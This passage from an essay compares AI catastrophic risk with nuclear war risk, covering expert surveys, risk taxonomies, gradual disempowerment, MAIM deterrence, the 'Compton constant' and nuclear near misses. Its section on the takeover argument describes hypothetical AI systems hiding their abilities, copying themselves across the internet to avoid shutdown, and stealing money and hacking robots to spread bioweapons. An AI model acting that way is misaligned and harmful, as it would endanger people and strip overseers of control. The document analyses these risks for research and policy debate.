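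People who work on existential risk full time disagree too. In February 2026, before a summit on the subject, 59 attendees answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Forty-three of them wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, but those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 tended to want more, and those who expected this later tended to want less. An answer of "less" may only mean that the respondent thought the topic already got plenty of attention. Critics in the comments objected that the organisers had drawn mostly on one cluster of opinion. If they are right, the split over misaligned AI is more striking, because it appeared among people who would be expected to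 agree.

Some of the disagreement among experts may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts know little about the field's core concepts, and that those who know least are the least worried. Experts can also seem to agree when they don't. Insiders like to compare their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so two people who both say 20 percent could be worried about different outcomes.

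### Counting the dangers

Researchers at MIT maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks drawn from published frameworks. They classify each risk in a causal taxonomy, by how, when and why it arises, and in a domain taxonomy, by subject, such as misinformation. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced a fourth version in December, which added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories, bringing the total to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

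That number probably overstates how many different dangers there are, because it counts entries, and 74 frameworks that cover similar ground are likely to list many of the same dangers under different names. The number of subdomains is a better guide to how many kinds of danger there are, and it has hardly changed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) gives 23, and the version that Saeri and colleagues used has 24. Most of the new entries evidently fit under existing subdomains.

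An early finding from the project is better evidence for the view. Researchers at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) and their colleagues found that even the most thorough framework missed about 30 percent of the risks in the whole collection. People who set out to list the dangers of AI, with no limit on length, still produced noticeably different lists.

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* tries to explain how six catastrophic risks would come about, which a list of harms doesn't do. The six are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. For each one, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws the steps between them. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the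 event is the release of an agent such as a virus, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the skills as a hazard rather than a harm because they are also useful in medicine.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI causes it by succeeding or by failing, whether one system or many are involved, and whether the path to harm is linear or runs through feedback loops. The weapons risk is intentional, comes from a capable model and follows a linear path. Chin labels its reach "internalized", meaning the harm mostly falls on those directly involved. That label fits a pandemic poorly, because a pandemic would mostly harm people who had no part in causing it.

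The dimensions help because risks with different profiles need different remedies. Checking customers' identities can help against deliberate misuse, but not against accidents. Traditional risk management suits a linear path. For a non-linear one, Chin recommends analysing the whole system, since small failures can combine even when every part works as intended. Chin picked the first three risks because AI companies already test for the capabilities behind them. The companies' tests therefore cover the risks that are easiest to test for, and there is little reason to expect those to be the worst.

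### When a remedy makes another danger worse

The July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory sorts bad futures into families, including misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a worldwide shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many things go wrong and no single cause stands out. It explains that people often can't work through these dangers one at a time, because some call for more control over AI and others for wider distribution of it.

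Restricting access to the most powerful models is the clearest example. If a government lets only vetted companies and agencies use them, a terrorist group that lacks expertise in biology can't get it from those models. But the vetted few then have tools that everyone else lacks. The essayist points out that AI agents would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government ordered them to go after its opponents. Journalists, courts and legislators could use strong models to monitor that government, but under this policy they might not have access to any.

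The policy also has drawbacks for security. The essayist expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes bugs cheaper to fix and lets a small hospital have round-the-clock protection, but defenders need access to AI to get these benefits. In biology the balance is less clear, and the essayist accepts restrictions to gain time. Those restrictions can't last, because models that anyone can download keep improving.

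In the essayist's sketch of the hot mess, restricting access to AI is one of the steps to disaster. Job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and withdraws new models from general use. The best systems then run only inside AI companies and security agencies, and rumours spread about what they can do. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

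This is a story, and a different author could write one in which open access leads to the disaster. The essayist's disclaimer that the opinions are not those of OpenAI also suggests a link to a company that sells access to models. Still, the two aims do conflict, though not completely. The essayist supports narrow restrictions on specific, measurable risks, and suggests that monitoring can deter misuse without shutting people out, because a North Korean intelligence officer who expects to be caught may not try. Some proposals for a pause in AI development also include full transparency about research, which would spread power rather than concentrate it.

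Nuclear policy had the same problem. The essayist notes that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons entrenched the countries that had already tested them, and that people judged the treaty worthwhile anyway. That judgement was easier because nuclear war was so much worse than an unfair treaty. Without a dominant worst case, AI policy can't be settled that way, and each restriction has to be weighed against the dangers it increases.

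### Catastrophe without a decisive event

Most of these scenarios include an event that a historian could date. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that the usual definitions assume such an event. Toby Ord, for example, treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophes begin instead with harms that people usually class as ethical or social problems.

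Kasirzadeh's main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Together, these could leave a society so fragile that stopping the event that triggers its collapse might achieve little, because the next shock could also cause it to collapse.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no shock. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending.

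If AI takes over most of the work, that second reason weakens, and the first weakens with it. A company that insists on human oversight becomes less competitive than one that delegates decisions to AI. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which speeds up the change. In the milder version, people stay well off while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks prosperous.

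Gradual disempowerment requires neither a breakthrough in AI nor a plot by AI systems. Each system could do exactly what its operator asks, so safety testing that examined the models one by one would find nothing wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring society instead. They would track AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand their own laws. But they concede that there is often no outside standard to measure against, and they leave open where the points of no return might be. They specify the mechanism quite well, but not the size or timing of the harm.

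They also find conflicts between remedies. If AI leaves people without wages, a government can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This fixes the economic problem but makes the political one more dangerous, because citizens then depend on the government for their living and it no longer depends on them for revenue.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback that makes things worse but hardly any that makes them better, such as protest, backlash or political conflict. Jedlička considers this implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. Kulveit's team do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their wealth to shape policy and opinion. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail, so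 Jedlička's criticism seems largely fair.

But it doesn't narrow the list of worst cases. Jedlička also describes a "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, and which could happen before such AI exists. If that is a real possibility, it adds another worst case to the list.

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compared AI with nuclear winter in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), focusing on harm that spreads from one system to another. They worry that comparing AI to the immediate effects of nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. In their view, AI is already setting off chains of disruption, which people waiting for machine overlords may overlook.

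Disinformation, polarisation and lost trust spread harm much as nuclear winter does, but they start differently. Nuclear winter follows from a nuclear war, so preventing the war prevents the winter, while these other harms have many separate beginnings. Nuclear winter makes nuclear war more dominant as a worst case, because it adds to the harm that preventing one event would avoid.

### Preparing for harm without predicting it

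If nobody can say which catastrophe to expect, it makes sense to invest in measures that help against many of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that policymakers should prioritize resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. One of their reasons is that the information available to a model often doesn't show what its work will be used for. A persuasive email may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, so email filters and banks are the best places to stop the fraud.

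They returned to the argument in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The three now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

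The Windows on Theory essay gives more concrete examples. Early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment would help in any pandemic, whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would make it harder for people who had learned the theory from AI to get the materials. People can fund these measures without first agreeing on which scenario is most likely.

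Resilience helps only if society can recover, so it offers little protection against extinction or an irreversible takeover. It also depends on working institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may damage the mechanisms a society uses to correct its course. A country could have excellent vaccines and secure hospitals and still lose the ability to govern itself. Resilience is therefore a good response to uncertainty about medium-sized disasters, but a weaker one to the outcomes that people worried about AI fear most.

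### Whether the list is really so long

A list of AI risks has one entry for each risk, however severe. The 24 risks in the Delphi study include unequal performance across groups of users and the use of AI to cause mass harm. Both deserve attention, but only the second is a plausible worst case. Removing the lesser harms would make the list much shorter.

Some of the remaining entries may also share a cause. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can enable cyberattacks, produce disinformation and speed up work on weapons, so a safeguard on the model could reduce several risks at once. Their categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between developers contributes to many of the listed risks too, because a company that slows down to make its model safer bears the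 burden alone while everyone shares the benefit.

If the worst cases shared a cause, governments could target it without agreeing on which outcome is worst. That would not address every risk, because safeguards on a model do little about who owns it or who loses a job to it. Even assuming that companies and governments take sensible, affordable precautions, the experts estimated an 11 percent chance of catastrophe from centralised power and the same from inequality.

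Clarke and colleagues asked experts which catastrophe was most likely, Saeri and colleagues asked about harm within five years, and the summit's organisers asked where more effort should go. None of them asked which outcome would be worst if it happened. A researcher who considered misuse more likely but an AI takeover worse would add to the apparent disagreement in all three surveys. The evidence is therefore strong that experts disagree about what will go wrong, but much weaker that they disagree about which outcome would be worst.

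## The view that loss of control is AI's worst case

Some people who accept that AI could go wrong in many ways still think one outcome is far worse than the rest. In this outcome, AI systems become much more capable than people, pursue their own aims and take control, and nobody can stop them. The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose title states their conclusion. If they are right, AI has a canonical worst case after all, and most other dangers matter much less.

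### The takeover argument

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, bases the argument on three claims. People could build a machine that is vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. They could do so fairly soon. Unless they align the machine's goals with human values, it may develop very different goals and put those ahead of human welfare.

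Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that such a machine is possible because evolution probably did not reach the highest possible level of intelligence, and because thinking is information processing that does not need a biological brain. When such a machine might arrive is more open to debate. The claim about goals relies partly on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that an AI, whatever its goal, will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and controls more resources. Even without malice, a system with a harmless task could therefore come into conflict with people who were in its way.

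This step is weak on its own, because a system won't necessarily adopt every goal that would be useful to it. Häggström adds laboratory findings that models misbehave despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Those findings make the step more plausible, though they come from systems that people could still switch off.

A superintelligent system might be much harder to switch off. It could hide its abilities until it was safe from interference, or spread copies of itself across the internet so that shutting down one machine would not stop it. If power grids and banks depended on it, people might not dare to shut it down. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* therefore treats control and alignment as separate problems and compares the four possible combinations. A misaligned AI that people still control could do harm, but they could correct it. An aligned AI that people no longer control would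 have power over them, but it would treat them well. A misaligned AI that nobody controls is the worst case because nobody could correct it.

Many different events could lead to loss of control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe three paths: companies and armies come to depend on AI until people no longer have meaningful control, one person deliberately releases a powerful AI agent without safeguards, or automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards. Nuclear war likewise could start in many ways and has one end state. The parallel is looser for growing dependence, a form of gradual disempowerment that needs no takeover.

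### Predicting the outcome without the route

People who hold this view don't think they need to know how a takeover would happen. An amateur playing a top chess program can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. Anyone who could predict them would play just as well as the program. Similarly, people might be able to predict that they would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, made a simpler argument to Democracy Now! in July 2026, saying that the smarter species tends to dominate.

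On this account, a scenario only illustrates that a takeover is possible. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch one in which an AI steals money through cyberattacks, as North Korea has done, and copies itself to scattered data centres. It then hacks humanoid robots, which make and spread biological weapons. They describe this as a simplified baseline and say other plans could be faster and rely less on robots. Showing that the robots would fail therefore doesn't refute the prediction of a takeover, because an AI might take another route.

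The chess analogy leaves out the resources each side starts with. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes games its author played against a chess program that started without some of its pieces. The author won easily when the program had no queen, won two games out of four when it lacked both bishops, and lost about 20 games in a row when it lacked only a rook. The program was much the stronger player throughout, but the result depended on the size of its handicap.

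People would start with a large advantage over an AI because they control the power stations, chip factories and armies. To predict the winner, an analyst would have to know whether superior intelligence could overcome that advantage, and there have not been enough such contests to tell. The best reply is that an AI, unlike a chess program, could delay the contest until it had gained more resources, which people may hand over because AI is useful. That is reasonable, but it assumes the AI could wait without anyone noticing its intentions, so the prediction that it would win depends at least partly on how it would do so.

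If the route to loss of control is unknowable, developers can't wait for a detailed scenario before they start testing. A model's failure to carry out one particular plan is also little reassurance, because a more capable model could find another. Developers would do better to test for what most routes have in common, such as the ability to deceive people, copy itself or do AI research unaided, and for signs that the model has aims they did not intend.

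Developers can use such tests to decide when to stop, but knowing which results should reassure them is much harder. Nobody can safely stage a real takeover to see whether the safeguards hold. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that when AI systems design their own successors, developers can't repeatedly test the later stages at full scale without risking disaster. They have to extrapolate from weaker systems. Häggström therefore argues that developers should have to show before release that the risk is small.

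### Planning around one outcome

An agreed worst case would give governments something to plan around, as nuclear war did. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky drew the drastic conclusion that AI development should halt immediately.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* instead makes a legal argument from the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Small island states had made a similar argument in the climate negotiations. Vanuatu's ambassador said in 1991 that they could not wait for conclusive proof, because "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The paper applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that governments must regulate it before anyone can prove that it will escape control.

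The legal basis for this extension is uncertain. Courts and treaties have applied the principle mainly to the environment and public health, and lawyers disagree about whether it requires governments to act or only permits them to. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein also object that the principle can be paralysing, since both action and inaction carry risks.

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, instead describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is modelled on the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power holds back because the other would retaliate.

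MAIM starts when one state tries to build superintelligence, probably by letting AI systems carry out AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year.

Rival states have reason to fear the project whether it fails or succeeds, because everyone is in danger if the state running it loses control of the AI, and that state may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control. So they spy on the project and sabotage it if they think it is too dangerous. They might first pay insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training. If that doesn't work, they could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally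 threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state that expects all this has little to gain from racing, so it holds back. During the standoff, states that want the benefits of better AI have a reason to accept inspections, because inspections make sabotage less likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the major powers, because data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states agree on which actions count as escalation, build large data centres far from cities and avoid attacking those that only run consumer services. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much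 as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

| Question | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response? | A nuclear attack | A project that might produce superintelligence |
| When does the response come? | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What does the response destroy? | Much of the attacker's country | The project, if the conflict stays limited |
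| What must a state find out? | Whether a rival has attacked | How advanced and how dangerous a rival's project is |
| Can the other side try again? | Probably not | Yes, once it has repaired the damage |

MAIM looks like a weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is usually unmistakable, but no clear line separates an ordinary AI project from a dangerous one, so a state might strike a harmless data centre or miss a hidden dangerous one. The punishment is also much milder. A government may go ahead even if it expects to lose a data centre, though it probably wouldn't if it expected to lose its cities.

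MAIM also gives less support to the idea of a single worst case than its nuclear model suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues call the death of everyone the worst foreseeable outcome of a race to superintelligence, but the deterrent can work even if governments disagree about whether an AI takeover or domination by a rival would be worse. A government that dismissed the idea of a takeover would still have reason to sabotage a rival that might use superintelligence to dominate it.

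### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists in the 1940s also had to consider an experiment that might end the world, and people who fear an AI takeover often cite their response as a model. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that the heat of an atomic bomb could make hydrogen atoms in air and water fuse into helium. This would release more heat, and the reaction might consume the whole atmosphere. That July, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them.

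Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the answer in report LA-602. They concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. When nitrogen nuclei get hot enough, they react and release energy. Hot electrons radiate energy away, and most of it escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the energy escapes, so they compared these two rates.

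Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the figure for one especially energetic reaction.

Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to a low of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). To sustain a reaction, a bomb would have had to heat over 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature, and none of the planned bombs could come close. In such a large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy through collisions with light, an effect called Compton scattering.

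*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) explains that the report also covered clouds of steam over the oceans and found them less dangerous than nitrogen. The report allowed for a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Häggström writes that the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, went ahead in July 1945 despite this warning. But LA-602 dates from 1946 and, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, summarised calculations made for the project. The people who approved the test must have relied on earlier work. Some of them were confident enough to joke about the danger. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that hours before the explosion, Enrico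 Fermi took bets on whether it would destroy the world.

LA-602 also predicts an outcome without tracing a route to it. The physicists didn't have to work out how a fire might spread, because the energy balance ruled out every simple way it could. But their method depended on including everything that mattered. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield five megatons, and it yielded 15. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) attributes the error to a model that left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the ingredients. An error that large would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, although LA-602's exaggerated assumptions and a temperature the bombs couldn't reach gave extra protection.

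### The Compton constant

Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release a superintelligent system. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying that it is not enough for companies to "feel good about it" and that they "have to calculate the percentage". His own calculation came to 90 percent. He thinks that if several companies agreed on a figure, this would create the political will for international safety rules.

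The percentage is the "Compton constant", which Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) define in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. They propose to estimate it from contests in which one AI tries to evade another's oversight, but so far they have tested their method only on fairly simple games.

They also show how the risk accumulates. Suppose people's control of a powerful AI is tested at regular intervals of length τ, each test has a probability p of failure, and a single failure is permanent. The probability that they are still in control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). If p is 10 percent and the tests are a year apart, this probability falls below one half in less than seven years. If p is three in a million, it takes about 230,000 years to fall that far. Häggström makes a similar point about model releases. If each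 new model carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 models.

The constant is named after a number that probably nobody calculated. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton said he would have stopped the test if the risk had been more than three in a million, and that the risk had turned out slightly lower. Hendrycks and colleagues present this threshold as fact and recommend something close to it for AI. But Kent, a Cambridge physicist, points out that LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Later accounts disagree on the number. The Guardian gives one in three million, while Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000.

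A more basic objection is that AI has no equivalent of the physics equations used in LA-602. LA-602 could compare gains and losses because both were amounts of energy, and it could put an upper limit on anything that had not been measured. No known quantity allows the same comparison between intelligence, deception and control, and no law rules out a takeover below some level of ability. Contests between AI systems can show how often one evades another under certain rules, but a superintelligence could ignore those rules. Häggström thinks the danger is severe but concedes that no reliable probabilities exist for the release of new models.

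Engels and colleagues answer that experts disagree so widely that any progress towards a number is valuable. That is a fair argument for research, but not for treating the result as a safety limit like those for reactors or aircraft. The Trinity story better supports a more modest rule that doesn't require a precise probability. Under that rule, developers would identify the worst outcome in advance, make assumptions that exaggerate the danger, and go ahead only if the system still looks safe. They would struggle to follow even this rule today, because nobody knows which assumptions would be pessimistic enough.

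### Agreed, specified, dominant?

Agreement is the easiest of the three properties to challenge. Even the median specialist in the survey by Clarke and colleagues thought other catastrophes were about as likely as those involving misaligned AI. Governments have shown less concern. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* finds that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty directly addresses the risk of extinction.

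People who hold this view can reply that the surveys had no question about which outcome would be worst, and that even someone who considers an AI takeover almost impossible might rank it as the worst. Until researchers ask, agreement on the worst case is only a possibility, whereas the nuclear powers have issued a joint statement naming the outcome they want to avoid.

The outcome is also only partly specified. Its scale is clear in the most extreme version, where everyone dies, but "loss of control" also covers permanent powerlessness and gradual dependence on AI. Proponents describe the mechanism only in outline, with few quantities, so analysts can't check it as they could check the Office of Technology Assessment's estimates of nuclear deaths. Proponents think this is unavoidable with a more intelligent opponent, and they may be right, but testers and planners still lack the missing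 details.

The view's strongest claim is that loss of control outweighs other risks. An outcome that kills everyone, or permanently takes away people's control, leaves no chance to recover and try again, so even a small probability of it could justify a large effort to prevent it. The strength of this argument depends on the probability, however, and someone who thinks it negligible will put pandemics or cyberattacks first.

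Some very bad outcomes could also happen without an AI takeover. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* treats humanity as a single group with shared interests, so the best of its four combinations is an AI that people control and that does what they want. But a small group could control an AI that obeyed it perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and better control over AI would not prevent this. Terrorists could also cause a pandemic using a model that remained under human control. Unlike a small nuclear attack, which is frightening mainly because of what might follow, either disaster would be frightening in itself.

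## The view that nuclear risk has no single scenario either

Specialists who study how a nuclear war could begin also work from long lists of scenarios. A government might launch a surprise attack, a local war might escalate, a false alarm might provoke a real launch, or a crew might fire without orders. A government might also use one small weapon on a battlefield and stop there, or terrorists might destroy part of a city without any war. These events have different causes and would have very different death tolls. On this view, "nuclear war" is just a familiar name for many scenarios, and AI risk seems more varied only because it doesn't have such a name yet.

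### Fourteen ways to start a war

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has one of the fullest lists, with 14 scenarios on two branches. On the first branch, a government knowingly launches the first nuclear strike, as the United States did in 1945. On the second, a government wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack and launches what it thinks is retaliation. The second branch is divided by whether a real explosion or a false alarm misleads the government.

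| What happens | Scenarios | A historical example |
|---|---|---|
| A government strikes first on purpose | Six: a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis, each escalating either intentionally or inadvertently | During the 1969 border conflict with China, Moscow told its Washington embassy to gauge how the Americans would react to a Soviet nuclear attack. |
| A government mistakes another nuclear explosion for an attack | Four: an unauthorized detonation, a bomb that terrorists built, an accident at home, an accident abroad | In 1961 an American bomber lost a wing and dropped two bombs on North Carolina. Neither exploded. |
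| A government believes a false alarm | Four: a military exercise, a nonmilitary event, human error, a technical fault | In 1960 a new radar system in Greenland mistook the rising moon for Soviet missiles. |

Debates about nuclear weapons usually focus on the three scenarios in which governments escalate intentionally, which are the ones deterrence is best at preventing. The other 11 all involve some kind of mistake, as Baum and colleagues point out, so two governments could start a nuclear war even if both were thoroughly afraid of one.

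To estimate the probability of a scenario, an analyst can break it into steps and multiply. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with Hellman's 2008 model of a crisis like the one over Cuba:

yearly rate of war = yearly rate of initiating events × P1 × P2 × P3

P1 is the chance that an initiating event becomes a major crisis, P2 the chance that the crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon, and P3 the chance that that use leads to full-scale war. From the historical record, Hellman estimated 0.06 initiating events a year, based on only three events, and a P1 of about one third. There is no record for P2 or P3, so Hellman tried values from 10 to 50 percent for each. This gives a yearly risk between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200.

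Baum and colleagues put no probabilities into their model because they thought it would take too much guesswork. They collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but experts disagree about how close these came. They also rejected the simplest estimate, a yearly risk of 1 in 72 based on one nuclear war in 72 years. Only one country had the bomb in 1945, so nobody could retaliate, and a very large nuclear war since then might have left nobody to count it.

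The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which the US Congress ordered, divides the subject differently, into seven classes of nuclear war and three of nuclear terrorism. The classes of war are preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic (a third party draws nuclear powers into fighting each other), accidental, unauthorized and misinformed. The classes of terrorism cover homemade bombs, devices that expose people to radioactive material, and sabotage of a nuclear facility. The committee warns that its classes overlap and that the list is incomplete.

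The National Academies committee is also cautious about estimating the overall risk. Past cases are too rare to give much direct evidence, and the outcome depends on what leaders intend and what they believe about each other, so analysts often have only expert judgement to go on. The committee finds it unclear whether an overall estimate would help policymakers much. It is more hopeful about narrow questions about a country's own systems, such as whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended.

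The contrast with AI is therefore overdrawn when it comes to causes. After more than 70 years of research on nuclear risk, two groups of specialists produced different lists of causes and declined to put a number on the total risk. People who list the dangers of AI are in a similar position.

### A submarine and a satellite

Two famous near misses show how differently a nuclear crisis can start. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy dropped low-powered practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, unaware that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been unable to contact Moscow for two days and did not know whether war had begun.

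Vadim Orlov, who was on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to assemble the torpedo and said that they would die but would sink the Americans. In Orlov's account, which the National Security Archive published in translation, Savitsky then got control of himself, consulted the second captain, Vasily Arkhipov, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

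Arkhipov described the danger differently in a talk in Moscow in 1997. History News Network reports that American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired more than 300 shells. One plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. According to the National Security Archive's account of the talk, Arkhipov said the captain could have ordered an emergency dive on instinct. He said that once they were under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or around it.

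In the popular version, Arkhipov vetoed the launch over the objections of the other two officers. Baum and colleagues treat this as uncertain. Sources conflict on whether the crew had the authority to fire without orders from Moscow. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain, but that the crew was never close to firing the torpedo on purpose. The officer did think there was a danger of an accident.

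The second near miss took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a time of high tension, when the United States was planning to deploy new missiles in Europe. The early-warning system reported one incoming American missile, then four more. Petrov judged that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he did so because a real attack would have been a barrage rather than five missiles, he did not fully trust the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

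Accounts of what Petrov did next also conflict. Baum and colleagues write that he declined to report the alarm. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a specialist website, says that he reported it as a false alarm. The website's account is probably better, since it comes from a closer study of that day. It praises Petrov's judgement but doubts that it averted a nuclear war, a claim that assumes the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles on the basis of a warning.

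Off Cuba, the Americans were using force, and the danger came from a frightened submarine crew that had lost contact with its commanders. In 1983 the Americans had done nothing, but a faulty satellite reading created a danger in a bunker whose communications were working. A working radio link would have helped the submarine crew, and better satellites would have helped Petrov, but neither remedy would have helped in the other case.

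### A winter that nobody had calculated

The consequences of nuclear war also took decades to work out. A few scientists worried early on about the climate. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), the US Weather Bureau considered it conceivable in 1956 that dust from a nuclear war could start an ice age, but did not publicise its study. Most experts thought the subject deserved little attention. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel compared the dust and smoke from a war to a large volcanic eruption. It concluded that the effects would probably stay within the normal range of the climate, though it could not rule out more dramatic effects.

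The panel had concentrated on dust and not taken full account of smoke. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight would be lost if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest. Physics Today reported in 1985 that nobody had quantified the effect before. Crutzen and Birks suspected that burning cities and oil stores would produce even more smoke. Their work appeared 37 years after Hiroshima and three years after the Office of Technology Assessment estimated the deaths in a nuclear war.

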